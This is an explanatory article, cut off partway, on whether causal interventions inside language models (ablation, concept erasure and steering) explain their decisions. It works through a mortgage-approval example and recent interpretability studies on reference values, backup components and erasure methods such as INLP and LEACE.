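# Do interventions inside an AI model explain its decisions? Ablation, concept erasure and steering as causal tests

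## What does it mean to explain a model's decision by a causal test?

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. One branch does this by experiment. A researcher runs the network on an input, changes part of its internal state midway, lets the computation finish, and compares the new output with the old one. This deliberate change is called an intervention. Suppose the altered part represented an applicant's credit score, and the change turned a loan denial into an approval. People disagree about whether such a result explains the original decision, that is, whether it shows that the model denied the loan because of the credit score. The answer matters to anyone who must give reasons for what a model does, including lenders in the United States, who must give rejected applicants specific and accurate ones.

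### One application, from text to decision

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England tested language models on a simple mortgage task. They wrote synthetic applications, each listing a name, a credit-score bucket, an annual income, a requested loan amount, a loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and a county. They instructed the model to act as an expert mortgage underwriter and reply with a single letter, A to approve or B to deny. Their main test model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer model from Google with openly available weights.

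The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. Every layer then revises the list at every position. The list at one layer and one position is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the revision is an addition, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes in this form:

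h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

Here h(l) is the activation after layer l. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward step transforms the information at the current position. The running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

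The decision forms at the last position, just before the answer letter. By then, attention has had 48 layers in which to carry over information from the name, the credit score and the income. A final matrix converts the activation into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked all tokens except A and B and took the difference between the two remaining scores:

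M = logit(A) − logit(B)

The model approves when M is above zero and denies otherwise. If the two tokens are the only options, the probability of approval is 1/(1 + e^(−M)), so at a margin of −0.5 the model denies even though approval has a probability of about 38%.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists logit differences among the popular metrics for interventions. They are useful because they show effects too small to change the decision. Suppose two loan applicants have logit differences, or margins, of −0.5 and −4, and an intervention adds 0.8 to both. Both margins change by the same amount, but only the first rises above zero, so only that applicant gets the loan. The flip rate, the share of decisions that an intervention reverses, therefore depends on how close the cases were to begin with as well as on how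 strong the intervention was.

### Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

An activation contains thousands of unlabeled numbers, so researchers look for features, internal variables that stand for properties of the input, such as income. The term "feature" has no agreed definition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it geometrically, as any subspace of the activation space, and treat whether a given subspace means anything to a human as a separate empirical question. This separation is useful because researchers can easily give a feature a name that is hard to justify.

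Often the candidate is a direction, a line in activation space along which some property seems to vary. One way to find a direction is to average the differences between paired activations. Tripathy and Buckmann made pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, with one name more typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Averaging the difference in activations over 1,500 pairs gave them a direction associated with race. The dot product of any activation with that direction measures how far the activation lies along it. This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions or other linear subspaces.

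Subtracting averages works only for a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without one. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction and each f is its strength on the current input. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength, so most f values end up at zero. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, because models may represent more features than they have dimensions. Researchers label an entry by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

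The sum is only approximate, and Ferrando and colleagues cite leftover errors of 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Joshi and colleagues point out that several different dictionaries can meet the training objective about equally well, so an entry labelled "low credit score" is a candidate that still needs testing. Researchers may not need a dictionary, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the individual neurons of the feed-forward layers form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

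### Concepts that a model holds but may not use

The simplest way to look for a concept is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. If a probe can predict from the residual stream whether an applicant's credit score is below 600, the residual stream contains that information, but the later layers may not use it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a case in which they knew beforehand that tense could not help with the task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, some on ordinary examples and others on examples whose main verbs were all in the past tense. They then used probes to predict tense from both sets of networks. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense-only training, where guessing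 would give 50%. The networks had encoded tense equally well whether or not it was useful for the task.

Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the same type of network started with random vectors, probe accuracy was only about 61%. These were small models of an older kind, but the finding is, if anything, more worrying for a large language model, which already contains a vast amount of information learned for other purposes when it processes a mortgage application. The probe itself can also mislead, because it can score well by memorising individual words (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026).

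### Intervening instead of observing

The standard notation for an intervention comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which do(X = x) means that someone sets the variable X to x from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. This differs from observing that X equals x. Suppose that in a bank's files, applicants with high loan-to-value ratios also tend to have low incomes. The approval rate among files with a ratio of 95% then reflects the influence of both the ratio and income. The approval rate under do(ratio = 95%) is the rate the bank would see if it changed the ratio to 95% in every file and left the incomes unchanged.

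The same notation works inside a network. Run the model on application x, replace an internal value h with some other value h̃, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the margins:

effect = M(x) − M(x | do(h = h̃))

When h̃ stands for the absence of something, this is a removal effect. The researcher chooses what counts as absence. It might be zero, the average over many applications, or the value from another applicant's file, and each can give a different result. Ferrando and colleagues warn that using zero in particular may push the model into states it would never reach on real text.

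Four kinds of intervention are common in this research. Ablation replaces a feature's value with a reference value, such as zero or the average. Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier of a given kind can no longer detect a concept in them. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to shift the output in a chosen way. Interchange copies an internal value from the model's run on one input into its run on another, for example from an approved application into a denied one.

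Interventions can distinguish what a probe detects from what the model relies on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual statements wrongly. They measured the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", a margin like the one in the mortgage example. They broke the probe down into SAE features and ranked the same features by how sensitive the model's margin was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features weighted heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on one half of the statements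 and tested on the other. The features weighted heavily in the probe therefore had some effect, but their weights were a poor guide to which features changed the answers.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) could read from the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B whether a gain or loss was settled or still on paper, a distinction that affects how much risk people take. Adding the direction for this distinction to the activations, at several strengths, did not change the median wager or the median risk rating. This null result is weaker than it looks, because a closely related direction barely changed the model's answers even when the question was whether the outcome was settled. The share of "settled" answers rose only from 14% to 20%. The concept may well play no part in the model's choice of wager, or adding the direction may be a poor way to manipulate the concept.

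### Three questions about one denial

Someone who asks what is behind a model's decision may want to know what the model represents, what can change its output, or what produced its output for a particular applicant. Joshi and colleagues make much the same distinction using Pearl's categories of association, intervention and counterfactual, and argue that evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not justify a stronger one.

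In the mortgage study, the answers differ. Gemma's activations differ between Black-associated and White-associated names, and the gap widens through most of the layers, so information linked to race is present. Adding the difference back in at certain middle layers reverses many approvals, so this information can change the output. But without intervention, approval rates are about the same for the two groups of names, so there is no sign that the name caused a typical rejected applicant's denial. Someone who had seen only the steering result could easily have concluded that it did.

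Even a sound result about interventions is usually an average over many inputs, which can hide differences between them. In one test, Tiwari and colleagues ablated the same 16 features on 800 statements. The answer changed from "True" to "False" on 86, changed from "False" to "True" on 4, and stayed the same on the other 710. The features clearly influence the answers over the set as a whole, but removing them didn't change the answer to most individual statements.

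A claim about one applicant is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what the model would have done with the same application if something had been different. Such claims are hard to check in medicine because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But a researcher can run a network with fixed weights on the same application twice, with and without an edit, and see whether the edit reverses the denial.

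Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in practice. The difficulty depends on how the claim is worded. A second run can show whether setting these numbers to zero would have turned this denial into an approval. To conclude that the model would have approved had it disregarded the credit score, we must also assume that the numbers stood for the credit score and nothing else, and that everything meant to stay fixed did stay fixed.

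### Faithful and plausible explanations

Someone has to turn the result of a causal test into a statement of why the model decided as it did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the plausibility of such a statement, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An underwriter would find "Denied because the loan is too large for the income" convincing even if the model had in fact reacted to the county. The paper's own example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

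They therefore argue that neither human approval nor usefulness shows that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Interventions are appealing largely because their results depend on the model rather than on what a reader finds convincing.

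Jacovi and Goldberg do not think any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or even single input. They also point out that a common test, in which a researcher deletes the supposedly important words from the input and checks whether the decision changes, assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. This would rarely be true of a mortgage application, where the effect of a large loan on the decision depends on the applicant's income.

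Many researchers also expect more from an explanation than an effect on the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the term "mechanistic explanation" for an account of which variables inside the model matter and how they interact. Such an account must identify specific parts of the network, fit with accounts of other parts, predict what the model does on new inputs, and be testable by intervention. On that definition, measuring a removal effect is a way to test a proposed explanation. That explanation must specify which variable matters, what it represents, and the path by which it affects the margin between approve and deny.

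## What does switching off an internal feature show?

Suppose someone proposes that a model denied a loan because an internal feature representing the applicant's debt pushed the margin below zero. An obvious test is to switch that feature off and run the application again. The result depends on choices the researcher makes before the second run, and a poor choice can make an important feature look irrelevant, or the reverse.

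### The steps of an ablation

The researcher first picks a feature, and the layer and token at which to edit it. On a mortgage application, a debt feature might be active on the debt figure, on the words around it and at the last position. After replacing the feature's value a, the researcher finishes the run and compares the margins. Three reference values are common:

- zero ablation: a ← 0
- mean ablation: a ← ā, the average of a over a set of inputs
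- resample ablation: a ← a(x′), the value of a on some other input x′

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant keeps the model's prediction error lowest.

An SAE feature needs slightly different treatment, because the model itself has no single number for it. The researcher instead subtracts the feature's share of the SAE's sum from the activation h:

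h ← h − f·v

f is the feature's strength on this input, and v is its direction in the dictionary. To set the feature to a reference value r instead of zero, the researcher subtracts (f − r)·v from h. The rest of h stays the same, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### The choice of reference value

Take a model simple enough to work out by hand. It computes

score = 4 − 3d

where d is the value of its debt feature, and it approves when the score is at least 0. One applicant has d = 2, and the average applicant has d = 1.5.

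| Run | Value of d | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −2 | Deny |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 4 | Approve |
| Mean ablation | 1.5 | −0.5 | Deny |
| Resample ablation, from an applicant with d = 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |

Zero ablation suggests that debt caused the denial, and mean ablation suggests that it didn't. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because zero ablation compares the applicant with someone who has no debt, while mean ablation uses someone with an average amount. Resampling can give either result, since the model approves only if the donor's d is at most 4/3. So the claim "ablating debt reversed the denial" is incomplete unless the researcher says what replaced the debt.

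*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the gap between the first two methods by splitting a component's value into its average and this input's difference from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the difference. In the example, debt takes 6 points off the score, 4.5 for an average amount of debt and 1.5 for this applicant's excess. The model also denies an applicant whose debt is exactly average, with a score of −0.5. Mean ablation changes nothing for that applicant because the feature already has its average value, even though debt still takes 4.5 points off the score.

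Ablation can also overshoot. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement value r on a common scale. They pair an input with a partner that should get the opposite answer, take the feature's values a and a′ on the two inputs, and compute

λ = 2(m − r)/(a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. The original value has λ = 1, the midpoint has λ = 0 and the partner's value has λ = −1. If the partner in the loan example is the approved applicant with d = 1, mean ablation lands at λ = 0 and zero ablation at λ = −3. Zero ablation has moved the debt feature twice as far as swapping in the approved applicant's value would, which makes it more like a strong push towards approval than a removal. In the language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, both methods gave a different dose for every pair of inputs, and the researcher had no control over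 it.

An applicant can have zero debt, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that a zero inside a network may be no more neutral than any other number. SAE features are a partial exception, because they are off on most tokens. Mean ablation is less natural for these features because the average of a rarely active feature is slightly above zero, so the edit switches the feature on faintly wherever it was off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that mean ablation changed results at tokens where the feature had not been active, which zero ablation cannot do.

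In many models, zero and mean ablation give nearly the same result. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads (parallel units within the attention steps) that mattered most to Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on grammar tests. The drops in accuracy correlated at about 0.99 in five models, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

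The choice of replacement value has a much larger effect when researchers keep a small set of components and replace everything else to test whether the set is sufficient. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros as the replacement, 5% with averages and 3% with values from other inputs. Zeros did best because they also removed everything that had been pushing against the prediction, which had nothing to do with the chosen components.

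### The choice of token

A feature is usually active on many tokens, but researchers often measure its effect only on the token where it is strongest. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, varying one training choice in each. All six began from the same starting point, so each feature had a counterpart in the other five. Two SAEs agreed on a feature's strongest token only 13.9% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected from picking at random among the tokens where the feature was active.

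This habit distorts comparisons. When Noël used each SAE's own favourite token, disagreement between SAEs about particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variation in measured effects. When all six used the same token, it accounted for almost none. Differences between tokens for the same feature accounted for 67.4% of the variation, more than the choice of feature and the choice of SAE combined. A single number for "the effect of the debt feature" therefore depends as much on where someone measured it as on the feature.

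Looking only at the last token is also risky, even though the margin is computed there. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports 548 cases in which zeroing a feature had a non-negligible effect, and in 213 of them the feature was never active at the last token. Attention had presumably carried its effect forward from earlier tokens. In a mortgage application, a debt feature could be active only at the debt figure, and ablating it at the last token would miss its effect.

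### Comparison with random features

Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so a worse output doesn't show that the removed part was responsible for the behavior being tested. The standard control is to compare the result with that of removing the same number of random features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used 20 random sets per test, drawn from features that were active about as often and as strongly as the ones under study. In one test, removing nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random ones left it at 93.6% on average.

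The difference between ablating selected units and ablating random ones is sometimes small. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* mean-ablated the 1% of units it had selected for each grammatical phenomenon, and accuracy fell by 7.9%. Mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.8%, so most of the drop was not specific to the selected units.

Matching the random features on strength is essential, because switching off a stronger feature makes a bigger edit. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, zeroed SAE features 303 times in Pythia-410M and found a rank correlation of 0.896 between a feature's activation strength and the change in the model's output. Noël shows that ignoring edit size can reverse a conclusion. The rarest features of a trained SAE had about a third less effect than comparable features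 of a largely random one, but about two thirds more effect per unit of edit size.

Which of those figures to use depends on the question. A comparison of how sensitive a model is to two features should correct for the size of the edit. The uncorrected effect is more relevant to whether debt made the difference to a particular denial, because the strength of the debt feature on that application is part of what happened.

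Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, because the meaning of these features is hard to dispute. They zeroed each feature wherever it was active and recorded the change in the logit for its word. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across several models and sparse autoencoders, this lowered the logit significantly more than zeroing random features of similar strength.

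The effects were real but often small. Switching off features for numbers lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, and switching off features for ordinary nouns lowered it by 0.06. Only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1 in either direction when switched off. In a loan decision, a change of 0.06 would matter only for an applicant almost exactly at the approval threshold.

Even a feature that clearly beats random ones may not stand for what its label suggests. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect bad grammar, using pairs of sentences in which one is correct and the other breaks a rule. They required three things of the candidates:

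- Removing them should make the ungrammatical sentence more probable, and do so more than removing random features.
- Removing them should leave the correct sentence alone.
- The effect on the ungrammatical sentence should be larger than the effect on the correct one.

Most candidates passed the first test, but very few passed all three. For rules about quantifiers (words such as "every" and "no") in GPT-2 small, removing the chosen features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.44, while removing random features lowered it by 0.05. But removing the chosen features also raised the log-probability of correct sentences by 0.13, so the effect was not limited to ungrammatical ones. Across 13 grammatical phenomena and six models, only one phenomenon in one model passed all three tests at the required level of significance. Hardy and Padó conclude that the features mostly carry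 general information about how natural a sentence is.

The equivalent check for lending would ablate the supposed debt feature on applications where debt should make no difference. If their margins move as much as those of applications where debt matters, the feature probably represents something broader than debt, such as overall risk.

### Why removing an important feature may change little

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that appears only once. The margin here is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other one. Munigety trained an SAE on layer 9 activations at the last token and found at least one feature for each of the study's 16 names that was strongly active when that name was the answer.

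Zeroing one of the ten most selective features lowered the margin by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8, when the answer was the name associated with that feature. It made almost no difference otherwise. Zeroing fifteen features at once still left 98.4% of the answers correct. Munigety concludes that each feature contributes, but that none is necessary because the model has redundant pathways.

The second result is weaker evidence of redundancy than it appears. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so removing them all takes away about one relevant feature when the answer is one of those names, and none when it is one of the other six. If each removal lowers the margin by 0.67 on its own name's sentences, the average loss over all 16 names should be about 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42. The measured loss was 0.39. A typical margin of 3.7 would stay positive after a loss that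 small, with or without a backup.

The features that responded most selectively when their name was the answer were not the most important. The feature for Sid was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the other name, and removing it caused a drop of 0.34. The feature for Jane was only 19 times as active when Jane was the answer, but removing it caused a drop of 1.16.

Switching off a feature that seems to match a concept has no effect if the feature is never active when the concept is present. Researchers often accept an SAE feature as a match when its direction and the concept's have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this practice in a small artificial network whose true concepts were known. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 best-matching features were never active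 when their concept was present, although only one of the 17 met the 0.90 standard. In a stricter rerun, Bal counted only features above that standard, and 3 of 18 in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one were still never active when their concept was present. The two in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999.

In those two cases, the network had stored two concepts as opposite ends of one line. The SAE gave the line a single feature that could not be negative, so it was active for one concept and inactive for the other. Ablating the feature had no effect on the second concept, even though the network stored that concept on the same line. When Bal tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small with a looser standard, one of seven matched features was inactive. Checking whether a feature is active takes one run and would catch every such case.

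The loan model can illustrate redundancy. Suppose it stores debt twice, as d₁ and d₂, and computes

score = 4 − 3·max(d₁, d₂)

For the applicant in the example, both values are 2. Zeroing either one leaves the score at −2, and zeroing both raises it to 4. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that debt plays no part in the decision.

Something similar happens in real networks, where later components can make up for a missing one. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described this in the language model Chinchilla 7B and called it the hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales activations and so enlarges whatever is left after a deletion. They traced another part to particular neurons in late layers, but thought the process was too noisy to have a single explanation.

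Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads can hide the effect of removing others. On the Mary and John task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small contribute much of the signal for the right name. Removing all three lowered the right name's margin over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

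Gong and colleagues also proved that no score based on removing units one at a time from the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from a useless component. Both change nothing when removed. Their solution is to remove the main heads first and then measure how much the effect of removing each other head has grown:

growth = effect of removing u when the main heads are gone − effect of removing u when they are present

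They used this quantity to rank the heads, and a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 67%. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure for their ranking fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

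Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea, suggested by the word "backup", that the other heads switch on when needed. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict, then gradually changed the signal in those neurons. If a component switches on when needed, its response should stay flat and then jump. Most responses were instead close to linear, with 68 of 81 later components responding reliably in proportion to the change. Of those, 52 had already been opposing the main signal, and their opposition weakened as the signal did.

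In the loan example, the term −3d might combine −4d from the debt feature with +d from a later component that partly offsets it. Changing d from 2 to 0 removes a penalty of 8 and an offset of 2, so the score rises by 6 without any repair.

Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten attention heads were removed one after another from Pythia-410M, the opposing heads' suppression almost disappeared and backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so a simple fixed link between them can't explain all of that response.

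Removing a feature shows how the network behaves after its later layers have adjusted to the loss. This is the right test of whether the model would have approved without the debt feature, but it can greatly understate how much that feature contributed to the original denial.

### What a null result can support

If ablating a feature changes nothing, the output did not depend on that feature alone. This finding holds only for the token and reference value tested, with the rest of the network free to respond. A model that still denies the loan after the debt feature is set to zero did not need that feature for the denial, but it may still have relied on debt through a copy or a backup. This matters especially when the feature represents race or sex, because a lender could mistake a null result for proof that the model ignored that attribute.

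A null result is more convincing if the researcher first confirms that the feature is active on the application and that the same edit changes decisions in some cases where it should. The null result should also hold when the edit covers every token where the feature is active, and when it uses more than one reference value. Because other features may carry the same information, the researcher has to remove related features together and compare the effect with that of removing random sets of features that are equally large and equally active. The results should include the change in the margin, with its uncertainty, as well as how often the decision flips.

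An ablation can also produce a null result because the SAE divides one concept among several features. After Cho and colleagues deleted a feature, they checked how highly the model still ranked the feature's word at that layer. The word stayed near its earlier rank for 96 to 98% of features with LlamaScope SAEs, and for 62 to 71% with GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma-2 models. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained, but they used LlamaScope only on Llama-type models, so the models themselves may be responsible. Repeating an ablation with a second SAE on the same model would help separate the two explanations.

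The results may also not carry over to other wordings. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the name features remained strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the Sid feature, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A lender that tested its model on one application form would need to repeat the ablations after redesigning the form, even if every feature still activated where expected.

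## What does erasing a concept show?

Ablation removes a feature that the researcher has already found, so any copy of the same information elsewhere in the activation survives. Concept erasure uses labels instead. The researcher collects activations from many loan applications, labels each one by whether the applicant has high debt, and edits the activations until no classifier of a specified kind can tell the two groups apart. This works however many features carry the information, so in the toy model that stored debt twice, erasure would remove both copies.

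The test assumes that a model cannot use a concept that no classifier can recover from its activations. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the main erasure methods, adds the condition that the classifiers must be flexible enough compared with the model. Most work uses linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. The later layers of a transformer are not linear, so they may be able to use information that every linear classifier misses.

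### Two ways to erase a concept

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020 as a way to reduce bias. It works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove the part of every activation h that lies along w: h ← h − (w·h / w·w) w
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and repeat, until new classifiers do no better than always naming the most common class.

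After the second step, every activation h lies in the nullspace of w, the set of vectors for which w·h is zero, so the first classifier gives every input the same answer. A new classifier with different weights can often still predict the concept, so INLP may need many rounds. If the concept has several classes, each round removes one direction per class, and the total can reach the hundreds.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only one step and no trained classifier. The method relies on *LEACE*'s proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" half of the proof is short. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for that class's average activation. For the usual (convex) training losses, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at this average score. So if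 all classes have the same average activation, the classifier can do no better than giving every example the same score.

An eraser only has to make the class averages equal. Many edits would do that, and LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that all directions vary equally and independently, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept after this rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, if the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, the formula reduces to

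r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the two class averages. The bracket is a single number, so LEACE shifts every activation along one line. A common shortcut is to delete an activation's component along a concept direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is the same as LEACE when the activations have an average of zero and a covariance matrix equal to the identity, which real activations generally don't.

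The guarantee doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure the high-debt applicants lie at −1 and +1 on some line, in equal numbers, and everyone else lies at 0. Both groups average 0, so linear classifiers fail, but squaring each position separates the groups perfectly. A feed-forward layer can compute something similar. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier without badly damaging the activations, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

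Even against linear classifiers, the guarantee is exact only for the activations used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data, the squared difference that remains between the classes can grow with the number of values in each activation divided by the number of examples used to fit the eraser. A lender with a few hundred labelled applications and thousands of values in each activation should expect some of the concept to remain.

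### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which grammatical properties a language model relies on. They used INLP to erase one property at a time from the final activations of BERT, a small model that predicts words from their context, and then measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

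They added two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, like the random-feature controls for ablation. The other gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer to see whether accuracy recovered.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
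| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, so Elazar and colleagues concluded that how well a probe detects a property does not predict how much the model depends on it. In the clearest case, a probe could identify phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which was right about 59% of the time, yet erasing them did no harm.

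The lack of correlation between probe accuracy and damage is weaker evidence. It rests on only six properties, and ranking them by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738. If we compare each erasure with its random control instead of with the intact model, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage is about 0.58. Six properties are too few to establish a relationship or rule one out. Elazar and colleagues warned against ranking properties by importance, because INLP had removed such different numbers of directions for each.

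They also found that erased information can come back. When they erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers presumably rebuilt it from information that linear classifiers couldn't detect. Similarly, if we erased information about an applicant's debt at layer 10 of a loan model, the model might rebuild it by layer 20.

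Later researchers kept the design but replaced INLP. When *LEACE* repeated the test with 18 parts of speech, INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The two methods also gave different results for where part of speech matters most, with INLP having its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the original six properties with all the controls. These are the word accuracies they found, against 94.1% for the intact model:

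| Property erased | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results can't show that BERT relied on either of them. LEACE and mean projection, a simpler method that removes one direction per class, passed the control every time. BERT seems to rely on these properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. The loss from erasing fine part of speech fell from 82 points to 23, and the loss from erasing grammatical relations fell from 87 points to 7.

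Coarse part of speech was the easiest of the three properties to read, and removing it did the least damage, which fits the original conclusion about probes. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had no data for phrase boundaries, the best example of a readable but unused property, so they could not run the same check on that example.

LEACE can also erase a concept at every layer, which stops the model from rebuilding it in linear form. The researcher has to fit the erasers in layer order, because each edit changes what the next layer receives. When *LEACE* did this for part of speech in LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser that meets the same standard, blocking linear classifiers, raised the error to 3.24. At least part of that larger increase must have come from damage to something other than part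 of speech.

### Erasing more than the concept

Collateral damage is easy to see in an activation with only two numbers, (3, 1). Suppose that the direction (1, 0) represents whether an applicant is self-employed, and that a later layer reads income along (0.6, 0.8):

income reading = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

Deleting the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and the income reading falls to 0.8. The applicant's income has not changed, but the two directions overlap, so erasing the concept also removes most of the income reading. If the model approves loans at readings above 2.2, the applicant loses the loan, and a researcher might conclude that the model had favoured the self-employed.

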